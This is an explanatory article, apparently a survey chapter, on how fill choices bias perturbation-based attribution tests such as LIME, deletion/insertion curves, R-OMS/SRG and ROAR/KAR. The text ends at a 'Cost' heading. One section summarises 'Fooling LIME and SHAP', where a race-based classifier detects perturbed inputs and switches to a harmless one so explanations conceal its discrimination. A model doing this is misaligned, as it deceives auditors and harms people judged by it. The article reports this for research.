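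A network that tolerates patches filled with zeros may still be sensitive to other fills. In *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023), ConvNeXt's accuracy dropped severely as out-of-context patches replaced more of each test image. A modern CNN may be a safer choice for tests with a flat fill, but researchers need to check its robustness with the fill they plan to use.

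All of these figures describe predicted classes or accuracy, so they don't show how much any single unit reacts.

### LIME and its dependence on the fill

Researchers rarely black out half a photo for its own sake. They do it because many attribution methods need the network's responses to partly erased images. One of the best known is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced to explain individual predictions of any classifier. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, describe the image version in five steps:

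1. Divide the photo into regions, usually superpixels.
2. Make many copies of the photo, typically 1,000, and replace a random selection of regions in each copy with a fill.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the more of the original photo it keeps.
4. Run the network on every copy and record its score for the class of interest.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the score from which regions are present, paying more attention to copies with higher weights.

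Each region's coefficient in the formula is its importance, and the highest-scoring regions form the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues used a grey fill, while the default in *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) is each superpixel's average colour.

Step 5 attributes any change in the score to the missing regions, so the effect of the fill ends up in the coefficients. Take a photo with just two regions, a snout and a lawn. Suppose that losing the snout lowers the "dog" score by 2, losing the lawn makes no difference, and a patch of fill in either place lowers the score by another 4. If the score for the full photo is 10, it is 4 without the snout, 6 without the lawn and 0 without either. The formula that fits these scores is

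score = 0 + 6 · snout + 4 · lawn

where each region counts as 1 if present and 0 if erased. The lawn gets a score of 4 even though the network does not use it. The ranking is still right, because the fill had the same effect in both places. But black stands out more on a bright lawn than on a dark snout. If it lowered the score by 5 on the lawn and by 1 on the snout, the coefficients would be 5 for the lawn and 3 for the snout, and LIME would rank the lawn first.

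To see how much the fill affects real explanations, Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours. They set red, green and blue each to either zero or full strength, which gives black, white and six bright colours. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the lists of top patches using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 patches drawn at random from 196 would share about two patches, giving a similarity of roughly 0.05.

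Averaged over the 28 pairs, the explanations agreed barely more than random ones would. Two researchers who differed only in their choice of colour could therefore have attributed the same prediction to almost entirely different regions. However, most of these colours are more extreme than the grey or local average that people normally use with LIME, so explanations from two ordinary fills might agree more.

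Jain and colleagues then tested whether the explanations identified regions that mattered to ResNet-50. In an ablation test, the experimenter erases the regions that an explanation ranks highest and counts how many predictions stay the same. Erasing regions in the order given by a good explanation should change predictions faster than erasing them in random order. They compared the network's own LIME explanations with those from another ResNet-50 with different random starting weights, those from a vision transformer, and random lists. Erasing regions according to any of the four changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate.

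Jain and colleagues conclude that the bias from erasing regions during the test outweighed any difference in the regions' importance. The explanations could also have been poor, since LIME made them using images with erased regions. The result does not show how much the explanations and the test each contributed to the problem. Either way, a fast fall in accuracy is weak evidence for an explanation unless erasing random regions lowers accuracy more slowly.

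The problem extends beyond LIME's random sampling. Jain and colleagues also tried Fong and Vedaldi's method, which searches for the smallest mask that removes the network's evidence for a class. They gave each of the 196 patches an adjustable weight and filled masked patches with black. In the ablation test, the resulting masks did no better than random lists or LIME.

Balasubramanian and Feizi found that LIME explained ResNet-50's predictions better when it erased patches with grey instead of black. To compare the explanations, they erased the 20 top-ranked patches in each of 512 photos and measured the remaining accuracy, where lower accuracy means a better explanation. Accuracy was 70.1 percent for the black explanations and 60.9 percent for the grey ones. The test also erased patches with grey, which may have favoured the grey explanations.

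They also compared LIME's scores with the outline of the labelled object, a test that requires no further erasure. On a scale where 1 is perfect alignment, black fill scored 0.020 and grey 0.078. With quickshift superpixels, the figures rose to 0.138 and 0.231. Grey aligned better in both cases, but alignment does not prove that an explanation is correct, because a network may rely on the background.

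Choosing a colour to suit the photo does not always help. Lindl and colleagues tried eight fixed rules for choosing the fill, including black, the average colour of the whole image and several averages of nearby regions. In a photo of a band-aid, LIME failed to rank the band-aid first under any of these rules. The researchers attribute such failures to fills that resemble the original region, or to regions whose shape reveals what they contained. Because the photo was a selected example, it shows that all eight rules can fail on the same image, but not how often this happens.

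Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, found a similar dependence in a method that looks for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a prediction when a fill covers everything else. With every fixed fill they show for one photo of a platypus, EfficientNet-V2 still predicted "platypus" from a set of pixels that contained no part of the animal.

They then pasted such sets onto 100 plain backgrounds and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. Across three CNNs, including ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-V2, and three photo collections, no fill was consistently best. A researcher therefore can't find the best fill on one network and rely on it everywhere.

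### Blacking out people

Jain and colleagues came closest to removing a concept in their experiment on MS-COCO, a collection of photos of everyday scenes with a box drawn around each object. They trained a ResNet-50 to list which of 80 kinds of object appear in a photo. In 21,634 photos containing people, they blacked out each person's box, except where it overlapped another object's box, and compared which other objects the network listed before and after.

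If a photo shows a player, a racket and a bench, the list should contain "racket" and "bench" whether or not the player is blacked out. If "racket" disappears when the player is blacked out, the two lists share one of two objects and have a Jaccard similarity of 0.5. Across all the photos, blacking out people changed ResNet-50's lists more than skipping the same regions changed a vision transformer's.

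Some of these changes may be legitimate. People often hold rackets, so a network could use the player as evidence for the racket. Removing the player would then lower the racket's score even without bias. The two networks may also differ in how much they use such context. Blacking out a region of the same size elsewhere in each photo would have helped separate these effects, but Jain and colleagues did not do this.

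The same ambiguity could arise for a single unit that responds to rackets, but the MS-COCO experiment measured only which objects the network listed.

### A classifier that hides its behaviour from erasure tests

In all of these experiments, the bias was an accident of training. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) produced a similar mismatch on purpose. SHAP is another method that scores features by replacing some of them. They used tables of data about people, such as criminal records and loan applications, rather than images.

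They started with a classifier that based its decisions entirely on a sensitive attribute, such as race. They then trained a detector to distinguish real records from the altered ones that LIME and SHAP generate. The finished system combined the two:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the discriminatory classifier and ψ is a harmless one that uses unrelated features. The system discriminated almost exactly as before on real people's records. When LIME or SHAP tested it with altered records, the system used the harmless classifier's output, so the explanations could show an unrelated feature as the main reason for a decision based on race.

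The trick works because altered records are easy to recognise. A photo with a flat black rectangle should be at least as easy to recognise, so someone could probably build an image classifier that behaves the same way. Ordinary networks aren't deliberately built to do this, but nothing in their training forces them, or the units inside them, to respond to a photo with the concept erased as they would to a natural photo without it.

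## Deletion and insertion curves, and how the fill changes their rankings

The ablation test that Jain and colleagues applied to LIME is one of several tests used to compare attribution methods. These tests erase a photo step by step, in the order given by an attribution map, and reduce the network's responses to a single number that researchers use to rank the methods. Because every step requires a fill, the ranking can depend on the fill as well as on the maps.

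### From an attribution map to a score

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, describe a version for colour photos called region perturbation:

1. Divide the photo into small regions and rank them by their values in the attribution map.
2. Erase the top-ranked region and record the network's score for the class it originally predicted.
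3. Erase the next region as well, record the score again, and continue down the ranking.
4. Average the falls in the score over all the steps.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)]

Here f is the class score, x₀ is the intact photo, xₖ is the photo after k erasures, and the sum runs from k = 0 to k = L. A high AOPC means the score fell early, so the map ranked influential regions near the top.

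Samek and colleagues erased squares of 9 by 9 pixels by giving each pixel a random colour, and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7 percent of the image. They tested three kinds of map on 5,040 photos from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels, did best on all three collections. On one collection, gradient-based maps did worse than a random order.

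Many papers call tests of this kind pixel flipping, even when they erase whole regions. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the most widely used pair, deletion and insertion. The deletion test erases pixels in batches, starting with those the map ranks as most important, until none are left. It plots the probability of the original class against the share of pixels erased. A good map makes the probability fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from an image without the photo's detail and restores pixels in the same order. A good map makes the probability rise quickly, so a large area is better.

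The deletion test sets pixels to zero, while the insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photo. Petsiuk and colleagues chose blur for insertion because a region restored onto a flat canvas has a sharp outline, and a classifier might mistake an oval outline for a balloon. They rejected blur for deletion because it leaves small regions too recognisable, and their stated aim there was to fool the classifier as quickly as possible. But the fill that lowers the score fastest isn't necessarily the one that best represents a missing region.

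RISE is also the name of the paper's attribution method. It fades random parts of the photo to zero thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high. On ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108, compared with 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the activations of a late layer. Its insertion area was 0.727, compared with 0.694 for LIME and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE may have benefited in the deletion test because both replace pixels with zeros. The insertion result is stronger evidence for the method because the insertion test uses a different fill.

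Researchers can also erase the least important regions first. If the map is good, this removes the background before the object, so the score should stay high for longer and a larger area under the curve is better. With the same fill, this is insertion run backwards. If a photo has five regions, restoring the top three onto a blank canvas gives the same image as erasing the bottom two. Both tests therefore use the same images, and their curves have the same area. The insertion test in *RISE* is a least-important-first test with a blurred fill, and the deletion test is a most-important-first test with a zero fill. If a method does well in one and badly in the other, either the order or the fill could be the cause.

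### Two maps, two fills and two winners

An example with invented numbers shows how changing the fill can change the winner. A photo of a black dog on a sunlit lawn has five regions of equal size. The network's "dog" score is 10 for the intact photo, and erasing each region lowers it by a fixed amount that depends on the fill.

| Region | Fall with grey fill | Fall with black fill |
|---|---|---|
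| Snout | 4 | 2 |
| Ears | 3 | 1 |
| Body | 2 | 1 |
| Lawn | 1 | 4 |
| Sky | 0 | 2 |

A black fill changes the dark dog only a little, but it leaves a conspicuous rectangle on the lawn or in the sky. Map A ranks the regions in the order snout, ears, body, lawn, sky. Map B uses the same order except that the lawn comes first. The table gives the scores as the deletion test erases the regions from most to least important.

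| Map and fill | Score after 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 erasures | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| A, grey | 10, 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 3.0 |
| B, grey | 10, 9, 5, 2, 0, 0 | 4.2 |
| A, black | 10, 8, 7, 6, 2, 0 | 5.6 |
| B, black | 10, 6, 4, 3, 2, 0 | 4.0 |

Each step covers a fifth of the image, and its height is the average of the scores before and after it. For map A with grey, the area is (8 + 4.5 + 2 + 0.5 + 0)/5 = 3.0. A smaller area is better, so map A ranks higher with grey and map B ranks higher with black, even though the maps and the network are the same in both tests. Map B ranks higher with black because it puts the lawn first, and black lowers the score most there.

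Wickstrøm and colleagues found a reversal like this with a small network trained on handwritten digits. They compared LRP, gradient maps and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, and changed only the fill. With uniform noise, gradient maps did best (area 20.23), followed by KernelSHAP (23.94) and LRP (25.19). With blur, LRP moved from last to first (19.31), ahead of gradient maps (22.96) and KernelSHAP (24.87).

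Insertion seems to depend less on the fill than deletion does, although in theory both should depend on it equally. Picard and colleagues found that deletion scores varied widely between fills, while insertion scores varied much less. They attribute the difference to insertion's starting image, which is already off-distribution. Whichever fill is used, the maps that score best return the image to something familiar in the fewest steps. Stable insertion scores may therefore partly reflect how quickly a map restores a recognisable picture, rather than how accurately it ranks the regions.

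### Choosing settings that favour a method

A researcher who knows about these reversals could exploit them. To test this, Wickstrøm and colleagues searched for the settings that gave a chosen method the largest lead over other methods. They allowed only choices common in the literature: three fills (blur and two kinds of noise), three batch sizes, and whether to rescale the maps first. This gave 18 combinations for each collection of images.

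On a set of small chest X-rays, searching over different settings could make any of the three methods win, although KernelSHAP's best lead was only 19.55 to 19.95. On ImageNet, gradient maps stayed first whichever method the search was meant to favour, but their lead over the runner-up could shrink from about 3 percent to less than 1 percent. The fill was not responsible for all of these changes, because the searches also varied the batch size and rescaling.

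Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every setting and averaging the ranks, so that a method can't rank first just by doing well under one convenient setting. On a scale where 0 is best, the averages over all datasets were 0.29 for LRP, 0.31 for KernelSHAP and 0.41 for gradient maps, with standard deviations of up to 0.31. The gap between LRP and KernelSHAP is therefore too small to show which is better. The average also depends on which settings are included. For example, adding several more kinds of noise would give noise more influence.

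Some newer methods make the choice of fill part of the method. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes a system that learns to produce attribution maps by optimising smooth versions of the deletion and insertion scores. If the fill causes the classifier's output to drop when a region is erased, training would reward the system for ranking that region highly. A good score on the same tests would then be weak evidence that the maps are right.

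### Why a random order can win

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, compared attribution maps with a random order on ImageNet photos by erasing individual pixels and recording the class score of VGG-16, a CNN. If this pixel-flipping test measured only the importance of the erased pixels, the random order should have done worst. But it lowered the score faster than Grad-CAM did at first, and this advantage faded as they erased more of the image. They saw this pattern with both zeros and random noise as the fill.

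Their explanation, which resembles the one Balasubramanian and Feizi gave for patches, is that random pixels are scattered, while Grad-CAM's top pixels form a solid area. Of the six attribution methods they tested, the three that also select isolated pixels consistently beat the three that select solid patches.

To separate arrangement from importance, Wang and Wang erased n pixels chosen at random from the top N in Grad-CAM's ranking. With N = 20,000 and n = 10,000, for example, the erased pixels are scattered among Grad-CAM's top 20,000. Erasing Grad-CAM's top 10,000 instead would remove pixels ranked as more important, but the scattered erasure lowered the score faster. It also lowered the score faster than a fully random order. The gap between scattered erasure and Grad-CAM's order was largest when n was about half of N, and disappeared as n approached N, where both methods erase the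 same pixels.

Both the position and the arrangement of the pixels therefore affect the curve. This complicates comparisons between methods that produce speckled maps and methods that produce smooth ones, because the same fill creates different artifacts in their erased images. Grouping pixels into regions before erasing them reduces the difference, although the regions can still be scattered or adjacent.

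### Forty ways to erase a photo

To find out how often the choice of erasure changes a ranking, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ranked the same attribution methods under 40 set-ups. They combined five fills with four ways of dividing the photo, into 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 pieces, and two versions of ResNet-50 trained with different recipes. The fills were:

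- the average colour of the dataset
- the matching region from a random training photo
- a colour drawn from the photo itself
- colours extended inwards from the surrounding pixels by a simple inpainting program
- new content from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

In tests on 100 ImageNet photos, erasing the most important pieces first produced 17 different rankings, and erasing the least important first produced 23. In one example where the most important pieces were erased first, integrated gradients ranked first of three methods when the erased pieces were filled with regions from training photos, but last when they were filled using diffusion. When the least important pieces were erased first, it ranked last with training photos and first with diffusion.

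Blücher and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would show which set-ups to trust. Their R-OMS score, short for reference-out-of-model-scope, measures how well the network still recognises a photo while random pieces of it disappear. For one order of erasure π, the area under the curve is roughly the average probability of the original class:

AUC(π) = (1/n) · Σ p(ĉ | xₖ)

Here ĉ is the class the network predicted for the intact photo, xₖ is the photo with k of its n pieces erased in order π, and the sum covers every stage from the intact photo to the fully erased one. R-OMS is the average of AUC(π) over random orders. A score of 0.6 means that ĉ has an average probability of about 60 percent across all stages. Despite the name, a high score means that the erased photos stay within the range of images the network can handle. R-OMS is also the score a random attribution map would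 get in the same test.

Changing the fill had the largest effect on R-OMS, typically moving the score by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of pieces, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the pieces. Diffusion gave the highest scores. Regions from training photos gave low scores, even though their pixels were real, because their content did not match the rest of the image. Simple fills scored better with a few large pieces, while both kinds of inpainting scored better with many small ones.

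Sorting the 40 set-ups by R-OMS revealed a pattern in the rankings. The most-important-first rankings all agreed when R-OMS was high, but when it was low, a random order consistently beat established methods, as in Wang and Wang's experiment. The least-important-first rankings showed a less clear pattern and agreed best at medium R-OMS.

But a fill can get a high R-OMS without erasing anything. Putting back the original pixels would leave every prediction unchanged and give the best possible R-OMS. An inpainting model that redrew the snout would also do well. In an appendix, Samek and colleagues found that a narrow blur lowered the network's score only slowly, even when they blurred the most relevant regions first, and they concluded that the blur had failed to remove the information. A fill that failed in this way would also get a high R-OMS, so researchers also need to check that the content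 is gone.

### Subtracting the reverse order

R-OMS also helps to explain why the two orders of erasure disagree. Write MIF for the area when the most important pieces go first, and LIF for the area when the least important go first. Blücher and colleagues measure how much a map improves on a random order in each test:

MRG = R-OMS − MIF

LRG = LIF − R-OMS

Suppose a harsh fill makes the network fail so quickly that a random order has an area (R-OMS) of only 0.1. The most relevance gain (MRG), a map's improvement over random order in the most-important-first test, can then be at most 0.1, so small chance differences can decide the ranking. The least relevance gain (LRG), the corresponding improvement in the least-important-first test, can still reach 0.9. With a gentle fill and an R-OMS of 0.9, these two limits are swapped.

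Adding the two gains cancels R-OMS and gives the symmetric relevance gain:

SRG = MRG + LRG = LIF − MIF

A random map scores 0 on average, and the theoretical maximum is 1 for every fill. Across the same 40 set-ups, SRG produced only 7 different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The scores were also steadier. The variance of LRP's score across the set-ups was 0.0005 with SRG, compared with 0.0110 for MRG and 0.0128 for LRG.

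Samek and colleagues had already defined almost the same quantity in their appendix, where they used it to compare fills instead of maps. They used LRP as the attribution method throughout and looked for the fill that gave the largest gap between the two orders. Two kinds of random noise gave larger gaps than either blur or a constant average colour. But the gap also depends, as they point out, on the quality of the map and the classifier, so a large gap can't show on its own that the fill is responsible.

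SRG also can't correct an artifact that affects some regions more than others. In the invented example, which uses a scale of 0 to 10, the LIF areas with grey are 7.0 for map A and 5.8 for map B. Subtracting the MIF areas gives an SRG of 4.0 for A and 1.6 for B, so A ranks higher. With black, the LIF areas are 4.4 and 6.0, and the SRG is −1.2 for A and 2.0 for B, so the ranking still changes with the fill. Because the falls add up in this example, the MIF and LIF areas always sum to 10 and the reverse order provides no new information.

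The drop from 17 and 23 rankings to 7 suggests that much of the disagreement Blücher and colleagues found came from how quickly each fill made the network fail in general, an effect that SRG cancels. The drop doesn't show that the ranking most set-ups agree on is correct, because those set-ups could share the same error.

*Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) uses a similar subtraction to address a different problem. A quality score for one map is hard to interpret without knowing how other maps would score on the same photo. The usual solution is to subtract the score of a random map, but a single random map may be unusually good or bad. *Evaluate with the Inverse* instead subtracts the score of the same map with its ranking reversed. For pixel flipping, this is again LIF − MIF.

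They checked how well this difference preserved the original score's ordering of maps. On tabular data with ten features, they could test all 3,628,800 possible rankings, and the difference kept 85 percent of pairs in the original order. Matching that with random rankings would have required averaging the scores of more than six. On ImageNet photos, using the reversed ranking preserved the order better than using a single random one for all five networks they tried, although the advantage was much smaller when they erased single pixels instead of 32-by-32-pixel squares.

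Eiras-Franco and colleagues also tested reliability, meaning whether scores stay stable under small disturbances and change under severe ones. For pixel flipping on ImageNet, reliability rose from 0.634 with a random map to 0.849 with the reversed map. The reversed ranking is therefore a good point of comparison, and it takes little compute. The results are weaker evidence about the fill, because the ordering experiments on photos used only zeros. If zeros distort the original score, a new score that preserves its ordering will also preserve the distortion.

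### Disagreement that remains without an artifact

Even with a perfect fill, some tests would disagree with each other. Suppose erasure has no side effects and a photo of a dog has four regions: snout, ears, lawn and sky. The network's score for "dog" is 1 if the snout or the ears are visible and 0 otherwise.

Map C ranks the regions snout, lawn, sky, ears, and map D ranks them lawn, snout, ears, sky. In the deletion test, the score stays at 1 until the last step with map C but falls to 0 after three steps with map D, so map D wins. In the insertion test, the score rises to 1 at the first step with map C and at the second with map D, so map C wins. Both maps have an SRG of 0, the same as the average random map, so SRG doesn't show the difference between them.

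Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two tests rank-non-equivalent if they can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They rewrite eight tests, including AOPC and insertion, as combinations of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each one, and how to combine the judgments. They argue that the tests disagree because asking for an accurate explanation doesn't settle these choices. A list of important regions could mean that the prediction depends on them, which deletion tests, or that they are enough to produce it, which insertion tests.

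On this view, a researcher has to decide what an explanation is supposed to claim before choosing a test. Concept reliance is about dependence, which deletion tests more directly than insertion. But deletion can still miss dependence, as the snout-or-ears network shows. Erasing only the snout leaves the score at 1, even though the network uses snouts when the ears are hidden.

Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of fill is part of the claim or part of the measurement. A simple formula shows how it can be part of the claim. Suppose the score is 2x₁ + x₂, where the first pixel has a brightness of 0.6 and the second 0.9. Replacing a pixel with a fill of brightness b lowers the score by its weight times the change in brightness:

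- With black (b = 0), the falls are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so the first pixel matters more.
- With grey (b = 0.5), they are 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, so the second pixel matters more.

The formula can't respond to the fill's border or classify the fill as an object, so neither result contains those artifacts. Both results are correct, as with the baselines of integrated gradients.

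A gradient map would rank the first pixel higher in both cases because its weight is larger. It would do worse on the deletion test with a grey fill, even though it correctly describes the network's sensitivity. Wang and Wang argue that pixel flipping is a fair test only for maps that claim to show how much each pixel contributes to the score. For similar reasons, they recommend recording the class score instead of accuracy. Erasing a dog's fur might lower the scores for two breeds equally, leaving the predicted breed unchanged even though the fur contributed to both scores.

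### Comparisons in which the artifact cancels

Some comparisons are safe even when the fill distorts every score. Suppose erasing k regions lowers the score by an extra amount c(k) that depends only on how much of the image is gone. If t(k) is the score that a perfect erasure would give, the difference between maps A and B after k steps is

[t_A(k) − c(k)] − [t_B(k) − c(k)] = t_A(k) − t_B(k)

The artifact cancels in the difference between the areas under the two maps' curves if it is equally large for both maps at every step. This requires the same network, photo, fill and batch size for both maps, and the artifact's size must not depend on where the erased regions are or how they are arranged. Two smooth maps that highlight neighbouring parts of the same dog may nearly meet this last condition. A smooth map and a speckled one do not, and neither do two maps when one highlights a dark dog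 and the other a bright lawn.

The artifact also has to be small enough that the score can keep falling after the first step. If the first patch of fill brings the class probability close to zero under both maps, the remaining steps can hardly distinguish between the maps, however different they are.

A test can also favour a method that used the test's fill to make its maps. Blücher and colleagues examined this with Shapley values, which average the effect of restoring a region over many combinations of the other regions. In a test that used the simple inpainting program, Shapley values made with the same program had an SRG of 0.47, while those made with the average colour scored 0.40. LRP, which needs no fill, scored 0.35, so Shapley values ranked above it even without the matching fill. A matching fill could still change the ranking of methods whose scores are closer.

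Deletion scores from different experiments can't be compared directly. Petsiuk and colleagues report a deletion area of 0.108 for RISE on ResNet-50. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) reports 0.411 for the same method and type of network, and 0.256 with a modified deletion test. So a method that scores 0.2 in a new paper is not necessarily better or worse than RISE. Comparing networks has the same problem, because even two versions of ResNet-50 can respond very differently to the same fill.

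All of these experiments used class scores. A researcher could draw the same curves for a single unit by recording its activation, and the artifact would cancel under the same conditions. The scales would not carry over, because an activation has no fixed maximum and the fill can push it above its starting value. A test of concept reliance, however, usually erases one region and reports how far the activation falls, without a second map for comparison. The whole artifact c(k) then stays in the result unless the researcher also erases a comparable region that lacks the concept.

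## Removing pixels and retraining the network

All the tests described so far give erased photos to a network trained on intact ones. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to remove this mismatch in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their test, ROAR (Remove And Retrain), trains a new network on photos erased in the same way. If grey pixels are common during training, the network can learn to ignore them, and any remaining loss of accuracy should come from the missing content.

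### The procedure

ROAR compares attribution methods in five steps:

1. Train a network on intact photos, and make an attribution map for every training and test photo.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each photo with the dataset's average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training photos, starting from random weights.
4. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test photos.
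5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are five networks, and average their accuracies, because each training run turns out slightly differently.

Hooker and colleagues did this with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the pixels removed. Lower accuracy indicates a better map. They also tested two rankings that ignore the network, one random and one from a Sobel filter, which ranks pixels by how sharply the brightness changes around them. A map that describes what the network uses should do better than both.

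They used ResNet-50 and three collections of photos: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes).

### What the network recovers by retraining

ResNet-50 classified 76.68 percent of intact ImageNet photos correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels, the same network's accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. Networks trained on photos altered this way reached 63.53 percent.

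Accuracy fell by 76 points without retraining but by only 13 with it. The remaining pixels still held enough information to classify most photos, but the original network could not use it.

However, the 63 points recovered by retraining do not directly measure the artifact. Suppose the original network recognised a breed by the fine texture of its fur. Scattered grey pixels would destroy that texture, removing information the network relied on. A retrained network could learn to use the dog's outline and colour instead, so its higher accuracy would partly reflect a different way of classifying dogs.

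The 63.53 percent also shows how redundant photos are. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a random tenth of them still gives a coarse picture of the whole scene. This works only if the surviving pixels are spread out. Song, Cha and Seo (*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, 2023) retrained networks on bird photos with 90 percent of each image missing. Accuracy was 61.95 percent when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but 5.33 percent when they formed a single rectangle. Erasing a snout also removes one connected region, so neighbouring pixels can't make up for the loss as easily.

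### A toy dataset with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct ranking of the pixels in a real photo. Hooker and colleagues therefore made artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features contain information about the label:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with y = 1 if z > 0 and y = 0 otherwise

Here x is a list of 16 features and y is the label. The random number z determines the label and affects only the first four features, because the other twelve entries of a are zero. A second random number, η, adds shared noise to all the features, with fixed weights d. Each feature also has a little noise of its own, ε/10.

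They fitted a linear model and removed features in the correct order, in a random order, and in the worst order, with the twelve uninformative features first. Without retraining, the worst order lowered accuracy fairly quickly, so it looked like a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75 percent of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

A smaller example shows why this happens. Write s for z/10, leave out the individual noise, and take three features:

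x₁ = 2s + η, x₂ = s + η, x₃ = η

The label depends on the sign of s, but η is typically ten times as large as s. A model can remove the shared noise by computing x₁ − x₃ = 2s, which always has the correct sign. If we replace x₃ with its average, 0, the same model computes 2s + η and does little better than guessing. A retrained model can compute x₁ − x₂ = s instead, which also always has the correct sign.

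On its own, x₃ contains no information about the label, and ROAR correctly shows that the task can be done without it. But the first model did depend on x₃ to cancel the noise, as the test without retraining correctly showed. The same applies to the 16 features, since a linear model generally gives the uninformative ones some weight to cancel η. The "worst possible" ranking is therefore the worst description of where the label information is, which differs somewhat from what the fitted model uses.

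### Which maps did better than random

Hooker and colleagues started with three basic methods: gradients, integrated gradients with a black baseline, and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that blocks negative values as they pass back through the network. They then combined each method with three ways of merging maps from 15 copies of the photo, each with random noise added. SmoothGrad averages the 15 maps, SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance.

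The table gives the accuracy, in percent, after retraining with 90 percent of the pixels removed. Lower is better.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradients | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradients) | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
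| VarGrad (gradients) | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

All three basic methods did worse than a random ranking. Guided backpropagation had a slight lead over random when 10 percent of the pixels were gone, but had lost it by the time 30 percent were gone. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. On Birdsnap, accuracy was still 65.02 percent after removal based on SmoothGrad maps made from gradients, almost as high as the 66.65 percent on intact photos.

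SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random on every collection. The two are closely related because a variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, and the average was small for many photos. Squaring also ranks a pixel with a large negative score as highly as one with a large positive score. But squaring without averaging brought the basic methods' accuracy only slightly below the random ranking's, so squaring alone doesn't explain most of the improvement.

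Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image. They left open why. The results for scattered pixels and rectangles suggest that the arrangement of the erased pixels could account for some of the two methods' lead. Song and colleagues also found that blurring a map usually improves its ROAR score.

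### Keeping the important pixels instead

Hooker and colleagues also tried the reverse, Keep And Retrain (KAR), which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. With KAR, a good map should leave accuracy high. They concluded that KAR was much less useful for distinguishing between methods. When they kept the top tenth of the pixels on ImageNet, accuracy was between 62 and 71 percent for nearly all the methods, whereas it ranged from about 10 to about 70 percent when they removed the highest-ranked nine tenths.

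The order of the methods also changed in KAR. Gradients (67.63 percent), integrated gradients (70.38) and guided backpropagation (71.03), which had looked useless in ROAR, were now among the best methods and beat the random ranking (63.60). SmoothGrad-Squared with gradients (63.25) and VarGrad with gradients (53.38), which had looked excellent in ROAR, did no better than the random ranking on ImageNet.

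In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this conflict to negative scores. A signed map gives a pixel a negative score if it counts against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest scores first, so strongly negative pixels stay in the image longest, even though they often lie on the object and are informative.

For example, suppose pointed ears are more typical of wolves than of dogs. ROAR erases the ears in a wolf photo, where their score is positive, but leaves them in a dog photo, where it is negative. Only the dogs then have pointed ears, so a retrained network can use the ears to recognise dogs almost perfectly.

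The ImageNet figures fit this explanation. With integrated gradients, keeping only the highest-ranked tenth of the pixels gave 70.38 percent accuracy. Keeping only the lowest-ranked tenth, as ROAR does when it removes 90 percent of the pixels, gave 68.20 percent, and keeping a random tenth gave about 63.5 percent. Both ends of the ranking were more informative than a random sample, which makes sense if the lowest-ranked pixels have strongly negative scores and are not unimportant. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern on handwritten digits, with 98.99 percent for the highest-ranked pixels, 97.02 percent for the lowest-ranked, and 78.62 percent for random ones.

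They also dispute that KAR is a weak test. In their view, Hooker and colleagues made ROAR look more discriminating than it is by comparing signed maps with squared ones, which don't have the problem with negative scores. In their KAR experiments on three small collections, integrated gradients always came first. They count this in KAR's favour because theory led them to expect it, but that assumes the theory is right about which method is best. KAR's clear separation of the methods is stronger evidence that it can be useful.

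### Cost

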